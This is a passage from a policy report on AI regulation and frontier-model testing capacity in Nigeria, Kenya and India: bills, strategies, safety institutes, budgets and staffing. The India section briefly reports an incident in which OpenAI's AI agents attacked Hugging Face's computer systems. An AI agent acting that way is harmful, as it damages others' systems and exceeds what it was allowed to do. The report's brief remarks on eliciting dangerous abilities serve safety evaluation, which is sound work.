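Politicians and the press have repeatedly said the bill was about to become law. In November 2025, the Senate and House committees held a one-day public hearing on it. Their chairmen promised that both chambers would pass it that week, and Tijani said the President was ready to sign, according to allAfrica (2025). Passing it that week would have left little time to deal with objections raised at the hearing. In January 2026, WeeTracker reported that enactment was expected by March. Channel Africa's *Nigeria moves closer to adopting binding artificial intelligence law* reported only that the Assembly expected to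 consider the bill by the end of that month. By June the bill was in its "final legislative stage", Salisu said at an event described in NALTF's *Senate, NDPC Collaborate to Strengthen Digital Infrastructure* (2026).

| Date | Expectation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Passage by both chambers and the President's signature that week | Neither; the committee amended the bill again in 2026 |
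| January 2026 | Enactment by March | No enactment |
| June 2026 | "Final legislative stage" | Still before the Assembly in July |
| July 2026 | Law "in the next few weeks" | The Senate adjourned later that month until September |

Salisu said in July that the bill had passed its second reading and reached its third, which is the last vote in a chamber. But the National Assembly's online tracker, *National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, 2025* (2025), showed no readings for the Senate's 2025 version as late as May 2026, though it may be out of date. In August, Buza and Taha recorded only the first readings of July 2024. By early December 2026, there was no report that either chamber had passed the bill, and Nigeria still had no AI law.

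Salisu attributed some of the delay to a United Nations convention on cybercrime, which the committee had to take into account. On 10 November 2026 the Senate did pass another piece of digital legislation, a bill to strengthen the central bank's supervision of large financial technology companies, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). The e-governance bill has little time left, because the current Assembly's term ends in June 2027 and an unfinished bill normally has to start again in the next Assembly. A 2021 bill to create an AI agency never completed its passage.

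NITDA might not become the AI regulator. Other bills before the Assembly would create a National AI Commission or a National AI Regulatory Authority. The strategy also calls for an independent regulator, and it's hard to see NITDA as independent, because its own centre publishes an AI model and part of its role is to encourage Nigerians to use more technology. It could still regulate well, but it would sometimes have to suspend the kind of product it had been promoting.

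### Who would do the audits?

If the bill passes, NITDA will have to write the risk classes, choose auditors, read the assessments and decide when a system is dangerous enough to suspend. It has not published how many of its employees could do this work. NITDA's March 2025 AI plan covers the agency's internal use of AI. The plan aimed to halve document-processing time and have 80% of staff using AI tools, and one of its four projects would use AI to help draft regulations.

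NITDA does have one working power. Under guidelines issued in February 2025, federal bodies need its approval to buy AI-enabled systems worth ₦10 million or more, so it should see something like the health chatbot before a ministry buys it. But according to African Arguments' *Nigeria Is Building an AI Economy*, neither this approval nor a good contract can replace public employees who can test a system and tell a plausible explanation from "a cleverly designed dashboard".

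A newer NITDA framework sets standards for designing, testing and certifying software before deployment (Agaka, 2026, *NITDA’s new framework and the future of Nigeria’s digital ecosystem*). This would give the agency useful practice, but ordinary software testing checks whether a program meets its specification. Nobody can write a complete specification for a language model, which may give different answers to the same question.

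Private auditors could do part of the work, but NITDA would still need someone who could recognise a bad audit, and that person would be hard to hire. The 2024 draft strategy cites an estimate that only 3% of Nigeria's IT professionals focus on AI and robotics, and it describes heavy emigration of skilled workers. Data Science Nigeria, with support from Microsoft, has taught staff at the data protection commission about AI governance. The staff probably learned a good deal, but Microsoft also sells AI systems in Nigeria.

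Other Nigerian regulators already have binding rules that require testing. Under a data protection directive in force since September 2025, organisations that deploy AI must try it in a low-risk setting first, monitor it afterwards and stop using it if they can't reduce the risks enough. The central bank's standards for anti-money-laundering systems require independent validation of machine-learning models every year, including checks for accuracy and bias. These rules make the company using the system responsible for testing it, which makes sense for a state with few testers. However, a bank that rents a frontier model could test only its own use of it.

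The most relevant group outside government is AI Safety Nigeria, a young organisation that runs a fellowship in AI safety and governance, reading groups and boot camps, mostly for people early in their careers. It also worked with the Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation worldwide, on Buza and Taha's survey of Nigeria's AI rules. None of this work involves testing models, but some of its fellows could become the evaluators a Nigerian regulator needs, if the regulator can hire them.

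The five rows for Nigeria look like this in early December 2026.

| Row | Nigeria |
|---|---|
| Body or duty promised | An independent AI regulator, an ethics expert group and a risk framework in the strategy; risk classes, annual impact assessments and audits in the bill; NCAIR and the National AI Trust exist |
| Legal basis | No AI law; the bill is still before the National Assembly; data protection and banking rules apply, and NITDA must approve larger federal purchases of AI systems |
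| Money | No published budget for auditing AI; public, donor and company money for research, training and data centres |
| Staff | No published count of people at NITDA or NCAIR who can test a frontier model |
| Use so far on a frontier model | None on public record |

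## What did Kenya's AI task force, strategy and bill produce?

Kenya began work on AI policy in 2018, a year before South Africa set up its commission. In November 2024 Kenya became a founding member of the Network, the group through which governments' AI institutes test models together. (The group was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025 and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.) Yet in early December 2026 Kenya had no safety institute and no AI law, and a Senate committee had just advised the Senate to drop the AI bill it was considering.

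### A task force on blockchain and AI

The ICT ministry appointed a task force on distributed ledgers and AI in early 2018. Its chair was Bitange Ndemo, a University of Nairobi professor who had once been the ministry's top civil servant. A distributed ledger, such as the blockchain behind Bitcoin, is a database that many computers keep jointly so that no single owner can secretly alter it.

The task force reported in 2019. According to the Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025), its members thought the difficulty in regulating AI was supporting innovation and competition while protecting consumers, market integrity, financial stability and human life. Market integrity and financial stability are usual concerns of financial regulators, so the task force's work on blockchain probably shaped how its members thought about AI.

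No AI law followed, and each document mainly called for another. The government's digital master plan for 2022 to 2032 noted that Kenya needed a national AI strategy. The strategy, released in March 2025, described the task force in a few sentences as an earlier policy effort and called for a national AI policy. In December 2026, nearly nine years after the task force started, the Senate committee wanted that policy in place before any law.

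Two smaller efforts came in between. The Robotics Society of Kenya, a private association, drafted a bill in 2023 to regulate AI and robotics, but it found little support in government or industry. In April 2024 the Kenya Bureau of Standards released a draft code of practice for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. The code would take effect only after the bureau finished it and the government gazetted it, and neither had happened when the strategy came out.

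### Eight words on a safety institute

The strategy mainly aims to make Kenya Africa's leading hub for building AI models. The ministry organised it around infrastructure, data and research, with governance among the supporting themes. Some of the plans are very ambitious, including a national AI chip factory within five years.

The strategy's governance plans are more modest, and in places more specific than Nigeria's. The ministry would write local safety standards and enforce them through safety audits and conformity assessment (checks, often required by law, that a product meets set requirements). The strategy doesn't name an auditor or explain whether audits would cover only Kenyan products or also the foreign models inside them. Auditing those models would require access and skills that the strategy doesn't discuss.

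The safety institute gets a single line in a table of projects: "Develop a national AI risk and safety institute". The ministry gave it no host agency, budget, date or list of duties, and the heading above the tables describes their contents as "options". The institute is better read as an idea the ministry liked than as a commitment. South Africa's withdrawn draft, by contrast, had a paragraph on what its institute would do.

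The ministry also chose to measure the success of the standards, audits and institute together by the number of safety policies and regulations adopted. The government could therefore do well on this measure without auditing anything. That comes close to isomorphic mimicry, although ministries also find it easiest to count documents.

The strategy is firmer on public services. It would make an ethical impact assessment compulsory for AI in the public sector, set new guidelines for buying AI and give citizens a way to complain. These measures matter because one of the government's priority projects is a chatbot that gives pregnant women accurate information in local dialects, which is almost exactly the invented ministry's product. An assessment could require midwives to read the replies before launch. The strategy's indicator for this work is a fall in reported incidents of unsafe AI, but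 a working complaints office would probably increase that number at first.

The ministry planned to legislate slowly. It would start with a "soft regulatory framework", let companies test products in sandboxes, and write an AI act "as AI matures in Kenya". The accounting firm EY (2026) also reads the strategy as a plan to move gradually towards regulation. But at the launch the minister, William Kabogo, promised to send Parliament an AI bill within four months, according to Citizen Digital's *Senate Bill seeks establishment of AI Commissioner office with Ksh.5M fine*. The bill that reached Parliament almost a year later came from a senator.

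### Who paid for it

Citizen Digital reported that carrying out the strategy would need an estimated 152 billion shillings (about $1.2 billion) or more by 2030, half of it for infrastructure. The ministry's project tables list no amounts, and there is no published budget for the safety institute or the audits. The ministry hoped to pay for an innovation fund out of the National Research Fund, but that money would go to people building AI.

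Foreign donors helped produce the strategy. In its acknowledgements, the ICT ministry's principal secretary thanked the German development ministry and the European Union, which worked through Germany's development agency GIZ, along with Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's Foreign Office. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data ran the project.

GIZ also helped shape the content. Four of the 24 people in the working group that guided the drafting came from GIZ, compared with three from the ICT ministry. The steering committee had seven members from the ministry and one from GIZ. Safaricom, Kenya's largest telecoms company, had two people in the working group, Microsoft had one, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had none.

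The ministry used donor money to consult widely, through town halls, interviews and an online survey, and the working group's members were chosen by a vote among a larger group of Kenyan AI specialists. Donor funding isn't a defect in itself, but it is hard to sustain. A donor can pay for a strategy in one budget cycle, while testers need salaries every year, and models change faster than grants do. If a foreign agency is the most likely source of those salaries, the institute's future depends on decisions in Berlin or London as much as in Nairobi.

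Little of the governance programme seems to exist so far. The national data centre at Konza, a planned technology city outside Nairobi, predates the strategy, and the ministry was counting on foreign companies for a further green data centre. In December 2026 a government technical committee made another proposal, a national framework against deepfakes and other AI-enabled cyber threats, according to Whitehead (2026), in *Kenya Committee Proposes National Framework to Counter AI-Enabled Cyber Threats and Deepfakes*. The subject worries the government a good deal. Raymond Omollo, the principal secretary for internal security, had warned of AI-generated manipulation before the coming general election, as Ngugi (2026) reported in *Kenya's AI Policy, As the Government Sees It*.

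### An AI Commissioner

Karen Nyamu, a party-nominated senator, published the Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026 (Senate Bill No. 4) on 19 February. iAfrica noted that this was two weeks after a High Court order on a petition about missing safeguards for high-risk AI. The bill had its first reading on 2 April.

The bill's centrepiece is an Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner. According to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026), an official summary for senators, the Public Service Commission would shortlist three candidates, and the President would appoint one with Parliament's approval for a five-year term, renewable once. Candidates would need a master's degree in a field such as computer science, data science, law or ethics, and ten years' experience in a relevant area. The commissioner could therefore be a lawyer with no experience of testing AI models, which would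 be fine if the office could hire people with that experience.

The office would be formally independent, but the President could remove the commissioner on the minister's recommendation for incompetence, among other grounds. The commissioner would chair an advisory committee drawn from the ICT ministry, the data protection office, the science commission, the county governments and civil society. Two members would be experts in AI ethics and human rights, but no member would have to know how to test a model. News reports also mention a third body, an AI Authority that would set standards, but according to the digest the commissioner would do that.

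The commissioner would have wide powers to enter premises, inspect systems and records, demand information from AI providers, summon witnesses, issue enforcement notices and impose fines. The office would carry out conformity audits, keep checking products already on the market, run sandboxes and maintain a public register of high-risk systems. It could also delegate powers to other regulators, so a health regulator could take over regulating the chatbots.

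The commissioner would sort AI systems into four classes, much as the European Union does.

| Class | What falls in it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Systems that pose severe threats | Using one is a crime, apart from exceptions in regulations |
| High risk | Systems used in critical sectors, including health, education, farming, finance, security, employment and public administration | Assessments before launch, records, human oversight, a place on the public register |
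| Limited risk | Systems with moderate risks | General duties, such as disclosure |
| Minimal risk | Systems with negligible risks | General duties, such as disclosure |

The bill's high-risk class is very broad. Most useful AI products in Kenya are in one of the listed sectors. For example, an app that identifies a sick maize plant from a photo is "used in" farming. Later regulations would set detailed criteria and could narrow the class, but start-ups could not count on that.

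Providers and deployers of high-risk systems would have to assess each system's risks and its effect on human rights before launch, then reduce the risks they found. They would also have to keep their datasets and documentation, protect the system against attack, and be able to trace and explain its decisions. Providers whose systems affect jobs would have to assess the effect and help retrain workers. All providers and deployers would have to disclose a system's purpose, how automated it is and what they had done about bias.

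In the case of the pregnancy chatbot, regulators could enforce these duties fairly well against the local firm. An inspector could visit its office, read its instructions to the model and go through its logs. But the inspector would not find the American model there, and the firm couldn't truthfully explain how the model reached a particular answer. Parliament's summary doesn't make clear whether the American company would count as a provider under the bill.

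The penalties make this worse. The more serious offences, such as launching a high-risk system without an assessment, carry at most a fine of five million shillings (about $39,000), two years in prison, or both. Obstructing the commissioner, including by giving false information or not filing a required report, carries at most one million shillings (about $7,700), six months in prison, or both. Directors who knew of an offence and did too little to prevent it would be guilty too. A five-million-shilling fine could put a small Nairobi start-up out of business, but a $7,700 fine for withholding test results would be trivial to a frontier developer, whose directors live outside the reach of a Kenyan court. *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026) also mentions fines set as a percentage of annual turnover, which could hurt a large company, but Parliament's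 summary of the offences doesn't include them.

The bill contains one power that could work on a foreign product. If the commissioner classed a system as an unacceptable risk, anyone operating it in Kenya would commit a crime, including local firms and ministries that had built on it. The ban wouldn't need the developer's cooperation, but the commissioner would need evidence about the system to justify it and would have trouble getting that evidence.

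### Too early, or already late

The Senate's ICT committee rejected the bill in October 2026. It recommended that the Senate not proceed because AI legislation should wait for a national policy, according to *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead, 4 December 2026). The committee only advises the Senate, so the bill isn't formally dead. But *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), by the parliamentary monitoring group Mzalendo, showed it still waiting for its second reading at the end of August, and bills normally lapse when Parliament ends, which will be at the general election due in August 2027.

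The committee's reasons were mostly about local firms. Its members thought that heavy fines, possible prison terms and constant compliance work would drive developers out of a young market. Ngugi found the concern reasonable because Kenya's AI industry consists largely of start-ups that have thin margins and no legal departments, and that adapt open tools for farming, health, lending and education. In March, Gichana (2026) had made a related objection in *Examining Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges*, that Nyamu was proposing hard rules while other countries were moving towards flexible principles. The government's own strategy also supports this side, since it put soft rules first.

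Nyamu argued that existing laws leave gaps. According to Nyarangi (2026), in *Karen Nyamu sponsors bill to regulate use of AI*, the Data Protection Act and the science and innovation act didn't set up anyone to oversee AI risks, but the commissioner proposed in her bill would oversee them. The newspaper columnist Monyango pointed out in *Inside Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill and the fight for accountability* that AI already influences who gets a job, a loan or insurance, and wanted institutions to stay answerable for the results. A law that arrives when the market has matured does little for a borrower whom software refuses a loan this year. The Data Protection Act partly covers automated decisions, but it was not written for chatbots.

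Some senators were concerned that the lack of a comprehensive framework might hold back start-ups. In a motion recorded in Mzalendo's *Senate Hansard* (2026) for 26 March, a week before the bill's first reading, they asked the ministry for a policy to promote AI. By then the ministry was already inviting public comment on a policy framework.

The committee seems to be right that the bill is too burdensome, but less clearly right to wait for the policy. The broad high-risk class and the criminal penalties would fall hardest on the companies least able to cause a disaster, and a shorter bill could have dropped them. The disclosure duties and the public register are less burdensome, and the government would have learned from them which foreign models its hospitals and schools were relying on. Waiting for the policy delays that information along with the bill's other provisions.

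Another critic, Latif (2026) of the University of Nairobi, objected in *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2027* (the title is off by a year) that Nyamu understood the harm AI can do to a person but had missed its effects on the country as a whole. Dependence on a few foreign suppliers is surely one of those effects, and the bill does little to address it.

Kenya would also find it hard to respond to a bad test result by cutting off access. On 2 July 2026 the technology site Techweez reported that the High Court had struck down a law that let the government block websites without a court order. The ruling sensibly protects the public, but officials who wanted to block a foreign chat app would presumably have to convince a judge first. The judge would want evidence, so officials would again need tests.

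### A seat in the Network

Kenya got its best opportunity for testing through diplomacy. It attended the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and signed the summit's declaration, as Nigeria and India did. Eleven governments and blocs agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Kenya wasn't one of them, but that September the United States named it as an initial member of the Network, without including Germany or Italy, which had signed in Seoul.

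The Network's ten founders met in San Francisco in November 2024. Kenya was the only African member and the poorest one. Australia also had no institute then, announcing its own a year later, and the European Union sent its AI Office. The Network accepted government offices as well as institutes, so Kenya could join without creating a new body. American officials never explained the choice of Kenya in detail. Relations between the two countries were unusually warm, and President William Ruto had made a state visit to Washington that May. A network of rich countries also had an obvious interest in including an African member.

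The Office of the Special Envoy on Technology represents Kenya abroad. Ruto created the post in 2023 and gave it to Philip Thigo, who also served on the United Nations' advisory body on AI. The envoy works from the presidency, which is a good position for negotiating with foreign governments and companies. But the job is diplomatic, the office has no regulatory powers of its own, and a new president could close it.

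The envoy's office is also separate from the officials who would use test results. Nobody from the office appears on the strategy's steering committee or in its working group, and the bill gave it no seat on the commissioner's advisory committee. If Kenya learned through the Network that a model handles a dangerous request badly, the ICT ministry, the standards bureau and the health ministry would each have to hear about it informally.

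The number of people doing technical work for the envoy's office isn't public. The government probably relies on outside researchers for much of this work, as it did for the strategy, for which none of the seven named technical experts came from the ministry. Although Kenya has no institute, it has gained experience by taking part in the Network's joint tests, including tests in Kiswahili. Neither South Africa nor Nigeria has comparable experience. A few people can contribute to a joint test that another country designs and leads, but Kenya would need a permanent team to run a test alone, repeat it when the model changes and defend the result against a company's lawyers.

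Nairobi has engineers who could join one. Techweez reported in October 2026 that Microsoft was closing its Africa Development Centre in the city, so some may be looking for work. A government salary would have to compete with offers from abroad, though.

The five rows for Kenya look like this in early December 2026.

| Row | Kenya |
|---|---|
| Body or duty promised | A national AI risk and safety institute, safety audits and compulsory impact assessments for public-sector AI in the strategy; an AI Commissioner in the bill; the Office of the Special Envoy on Technology exists |
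| Legal basis | No AI law; a Senate committee has recommended dropping the bill; the Data Protection Act covers some automated decisions |
| Money | An estimated need of at least 152 billion shillings for the whole strategy; no published budget for the institute or for audits; foreign donors supported the drafting |
| Staff | No published count of people who can test a frontier model |
| Use so far on a frontier model | A part in the Network's joint tests, including in Kiswahili; no test of its own and no decision based on a test on public record |

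## What did India's AI strategy and safety institute produce?

India has the largest public AI programme of the four countries, and its government is the only one that has done more than list a safety institute in a draft or strategy. But nearly all of the programme's money is for building and using AI rather than checking it.

In August 2017 the commerce ministry appointed a task force on AI, led by V. Kamakoti, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras. Its report in early 2018 proposed a national AI mission. In June 2018 NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, published a National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence that focused on health, farming, education, cities and transport. The strategy's slogan was "AI for All", an idea a junior foreign minister repeated at a United Nations meeting in Geneva eight years later, according to IANS's *India remains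 committed to shape safe AI future* (2026).

### The mission and its chips

The Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, six years after the task force had suggested one. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India’s Big AI Build* puts the mission's outlay at ₹10,371.92 crore (about $1.1 billion) over five years. The article lists six components: computing capacity, an innovation centre, datasets, applications, skills and finance for start-ups. It omits the seventh, Safe and Trusted AI. The Cabinet gave that component about ₹20 crore ($2.2 million), or 0.2% of the total.

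Spending started slowly. The government budgeted about ₹552 crore for the mission in 2024/25 and later cut that to ₹173 crore. It budgeted ₹2,000 crore for 2025/26. Even if officials had spent both years' budgets in full, the mission would have used only about a fifth of its five-year outlay after two years.

Computing capacity has the largest share of the outlay and the clearest results. By October 2026 the mission had signed up more than 38,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models, according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026). It had about 18,000 in January 2025. Private cloud companies own the chips and offer them at an average price of nearly ₹115 an hour. Researchers and start-ups book them through a government portal.

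*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the government set a target of 100,000 GPUs by the end of the year. In October, officials estimated that the total would probably pass 50,000 once a new tender for 10,000 was complete. The government plans to use 3,000 of those 10,000 itself.

Even half the target is plenty for testing. Eight GPUs should be enough to run most open-weight models, and renting them for a week at the mission's price would cost about ₹155,000, or less than $1,700. A shortage of chips can't explain why a government body in India hasn't tested such a model.

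### Indian-built models

The mission shortlisted 12 teams in its first phase to build foundation models in India. The first results appeared at the AI summit that India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. Organiser's *India launches indigenous AI with Sarvam, Gnani.ai, BharatGen* (2026) reports that those three developers launched models on 18 February, and Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* adds a fourth, Soket. Sarvam, Gnani.ai and Soket are start-ups, and BharatGen is a publicly funded project led from IIT Bombay. The models are designed for Indian languages, and some reportedly beat leading frontier models on regional benchmarks, especially at understanding documents. In November the government launched another family of models, Chariot-1, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission*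 (2026).

This is a real achievement, and the first launches came less than two years after the call for proposals. None of the other three governments has paid for anything on this scale. An Indian ministry that wants a chatbot for pregnant women can now choose a domestic model, and the state has a good deal of influence over developers that depend on its chips.

### An institute made of projects

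The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank with an Indian branch, reported that Indian officials had mixed feelings about a safety institute. One group thought it could be a bridge between rich and developing countries. Another group, of policymakers and people from industry, wondered whether it would become another regulatory bureaucracy. Several people who had taken part in international negotiations thought access to computing power mattered at least as much as safety.

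In late 2024 the government consulted industry, academics and civil society about the institute's scope and operating model, according to an answer in the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament. In late January 2025 Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute, the first 18,000 GPUs and the call for Indian models at a single event.

IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a "hub and spoke" design, with the IndiaAI Mission as the hub and universities, research bodies and companies as the spokes. The spokes run projects funded by the Safe and Trusted AI component. The government had already chosen eight projects in a first round, including explainable AI, AI governance testing and tools for auditing algorithms. It then invited proposals on watermarking and labelling AI content, ethical frameworks, risk assessment, stress-testing tools and deepfake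 detection. By October 2026 there were 13 projects.

Some of this would help the health ministry in the earlier example, because a good stress-testing tool could do part of the midwives' checking. But the project themes are about harms from AI in use, and none covers measuring what a frontier model can do with its safeguards off.

The hub-and-spoke design suits a country whose AI researchers mostly work in universities and can earn far more than civil servants, because the government gets some of their time without having to hire them. Singapore's institute also grew out of a university centre. But the design is a poor fit for testing new frontier models. A professor with a two-year grant has no duty to put other work aside when a developer releases a model. A company that offers pre-release access also wants to deal with one accountable team that can keep a secret, which a set of separate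 grants doesn't provide.

It isn't clear that the institute fully exists. In March 2026 the government's own magazine, New India Samachar (2026), described it as already at work with its partners. But in October Sudeep Shrivastava, the mission's chief operating officer, said that the number of projects would grow after the institute's "formal constitution", according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026), which suggests that this had not happened yet. The same month, the Hindustan Times ran an opinion piece headlined *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026). The institute is most likely a named funding programme that doesn't yet have its own director, staff and building. The government has published neither a headcount nor a budget for it.

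The institute published no test of a frontier model in its first 22 months, up to early December 2026. Britain's institute tested five models within about eight months of its launch, but it had a much larger budget, and companies had already agreed to cooperate.

### Outside the Network

India was not among the Network's ten members in July 2026, and there is no sign that it has joined since. The government doesn't seem to have explained why, and the obvious explanations are only partly convincing.

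India didn't sign the Seoul Declaration of May 2024, in which governments called for a network of institutes. It did join the ministers' statement at the same summit, which the Carnegie Endowment took as a sign of political appetite for a national institute. India also had no institute when the Network first met. But Kenya became a founding member even though it hadn't signed the declaration and had no institute either.

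Another possible reason is that India prefers forums where it has more say. In July 2026 its delegate in Geneva insisted that the global dialogue on AI governance must take place at the United Nations. In October Shrivastava complained that the United States and China were discussing AI safety between themselves, and said India and other countries must be part of the consultation. But India does join some groups led by Washington, as it did in February with Pax Silica, an alliance on semiconductor supply chains (Fortune, 2026). A likelier explanation, though still a guess, is that India expected to gain a lot from a chip alliance and little from a testing group.

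Vaishnaw said in October that the countries with the strongest AI ecosystems should agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology. The Network's members already work on that problem, and India misses out by staying out. Kenya, which has far fewer researchers than India, has had practice in the Network's joint tests.

### Existing law, until October

India's main policy document is the AI Governance Guidelines, which the IT ministry published on 5 November 2025. The document sets out seven principles and makes recommendations in six areas. Balaraman Ravindran, an IIT Madras professor who now sits on the United Nations panel, led the drafting committee.

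The guidelines are not binding. In December 2025 the government told the Rajya Sabha that India didn't need a single AI law at that stage, because regulators could handle many of the risks under the Information Technology Act, data protection law and the rules of their own industries. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) lists the harms the government had in mind, such as bias, exclusion and lack of transparency. Officials had held this view since the mission began, apart from a March 2024 advisory on untested models.

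The government also favours what it calls a "techno-legal" approach, which builds rules into the technology itself, for instance by having software label AI-generated images automatically. Ravindran admits that the technology isn't ready for that role. He said in a podcast interview, *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), that the committee had therefore also relied on self-regulation, voluntary commitments and incident-reporting systems.

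There is a reasonable case for using existing law, because a bank that refuses loans unfairly breaks the same rules whether a clerk or a model made the decision, and the banking regulator knows banks better than a new AI office would. The approach is weakest when the danger comes from the model itself. A banking regulator has no reason to ask whether the model behind a loan assistant could also help someone break into a power company's computers, and it would have no authority to make the developer answer.

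The government's position changed in the autumn of 2026. In September ministry sources still said that India had no reason to slow down, that applications came first and that a duty to report AI incidents already existed, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within 30 days. By 23 October he said that the risks had crossed a threshold and that a law was now needed, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026).

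He didn't say what had changed his mind, but Shrivastava had given two examples that month when he called for proper regulation and guardrails. One was Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model that the company lets few people use. The other was an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Both concern what a frontier model can do, which the guidelines had left largely to industry.

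The consultation paper missed its deadline. On 6 December the ministry blamed the delay on developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). That may well be true, but the ministry could use the same excuse next year. A government with its own testers would be better able to decide which developments matter.

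The government also has some power as a customer. Vaishnaw said it would draw up a list of approved companies, and only they could bid for central and state government AI projects. The local firm that builds the health chatbot would have to be on the list. It isn't clear whether officials would also examine the foreign model the chatbot runs on. An inter-ministerial group, created earlier in the year to coordinate AI policy, could ask them to.

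### What companies promised in New Delhi

The February summit, whose agenda had moved from risk to impact, also produced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. By Singh and colleagues' count, 13 companies and other developers signed them. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*, a consultancy's review, lists 11 of the signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Cohere from abroad, and Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket from India. Ravindran said, without naming them, that two companies declined to sign.

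The signatories made two voluntary pledges. The first was to publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their AI systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs and skills. The second, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*, was to strengthen "Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations". The Sunday Guardian reports that companies would work together to evaluate AI systems in different languages and cultures, with flexible tools and benchmarks for languages and regions that existing tests neglect.

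The multilingual pledge addresses a real weakness. If a model's advice on bleeding in pregnancy is worse in Marathi than in English, its developer is best able to fix it. But the companies would do the evaluating themselves. They did not promise to give any government access to a model, let anyone test one before release or hold back one that does badly. Ravindran said the organisers had kept the guarantees "lightweight", and he considered it an achievement that companies had agreed to measure anything.

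The pledges have produced little so far. In June Ravindran still described the usage data as something companies were promising. Some of that data would have appeared anyway, since Anthropic and OpenAI were already publishing studies of how people use their models before the summit. On evaluation, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, said in October that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". He may have been exaggerating, but the pledge had evidently not given Indian researchers a test he thought worth counting.

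The summit also led to plans for the Trusted AI Commons, an online library of benchmarks, testing methods and good practice for countries with few resources. Ravindran, who chaired the working group behind it, said Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia supported the idea. The countries involved didn't commit enough money for the Commons to develop its own tests, so it will collect existing work.

### Does building models teach a state to test them?

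The strongest reason to think India could test AI models in the future is its experience building them. People who have trained a large model know how to run one on hundreds of chips, spot overlap between training data and a test, and retrain a model so that it stops refusing. Testers need all of these skills, especially for elicitation. Sarvam's engineers would find little unfamiliar in an open-weight model from China or the United States.

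The overlap is clearest in language, since a lab that had never built anything in Indian languages would struggle to write tests for Indian contexts. AI4Bharat, a research lab at IIT Madras that has long built language tools for India, is developing such tests of safety and ability. They check, for example, whether a model recognises common local frauds or suspicious requests about Aadhaar, the national identity number. *Marking benchmarks*, a 2026 article in the IIT Madras magazine Shaastra, reported that the tests would be out soon.

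Vatsa's complaint suggests the opposite. India had already launched several national models when he made it, and he added that none of the scientific models used benchmarks developed independently in India. Building the models had not produced the tests. Developers mostly test for qualities they hope to sell, such as good translation and accurate document reading, and nobody pays Gnani.ai to test whether its voice model could help plan a cyberattack.

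The models also lag behind the frontier in the abilities that worry governments most. Ravindran said Indian developers had concentrated on other uses, so it wasn't clear that their models could find software vulnerabilities as the best foreign ones can. Engineers who have never worked with a model that has a dangerous ability will find it harder to elicit that ability from someone else's model.

Another problem is that the engineers with these skills work for Sarvam, which competes with the foreign companies whose models the state might want to test. OpenAI would have good reason to refuse a competitor pre-release access, and a court might doubt the competitor's findings. The state would have to hire some of these engineers itself, which the mission does not require. A state can also test frontier models without first building a national one, as Britain's institute did.

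Even an excellent Indian team would need the developer's permission to evaluate a closed model. Ravindran thinks India should use access to its large market as leverage. He expects the negotiations to be between governments, because he believes governments will increasingly decide who can use the most powerful models. India's market gives it a better chance of success than its home-built models do. It is already one of OpenAI's largest markets, and it can use that in a negotiation without having a model of its own.

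The institute could still practise on the national models. The mission paid for much of their computing power, so it could make future support conditional on developers giving the institute the full weights and time to test the models before launch. The institute would learn on models it is allowed to examine in full, and the developers would get a free inspection. Starting this way would cost little and need no new law.

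India's row for money is fuller than those of the other three countries, but its row for use is emptier than Kenya's.

| Row | India |
|---|---|
| Body or duty promised | A hub-and-spoke safety institute, announced in January 2025 and apparently not yet formally constituted; an inter-ministerial AI group exists; a consultation paper on an AI law is late |
| Legal basis | No AI law; non-binding guidelines; regulators use the Information Technology Act, data protection law and industry rules; the institute has no powers over companies |
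| Money | ₹10,371.92 crore over five years for the mission, with about ₹20 crore of it for Safe and Trusted AI; no published budget for the institute |
| Staff | No published count for the institute; outside researchers work on 13 projects |
| Use so far on a frontier model | None on public record; not a member of the Network in July 2026 |

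## What does testing a frontier model require, and do these states have it?

Kenya is the only one of the four countries known to have taken part in tests of advanced models, which it did with other members of the Network. Some tests would be harder than others for any of the four to run alone. Checking a chatbot's advice in Yoruba requires an ordinary account and people who read Yoruba, while testing the underlying model for dangerous abilities also requires specialists whom few governments employ.

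The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued its first joint guidance, *Best Practice*, in July 2026. It covers automated evaluations, in which software grades the answers, because the members expect new testers to start with those. It leaves out tests of safeguards and of expert-level ability, and gives no advice on building a test or interpreting its results. A ministry therefore has a good manual for running tests that others have built, but has to work out much of the rest alone.

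### From a decision to a report

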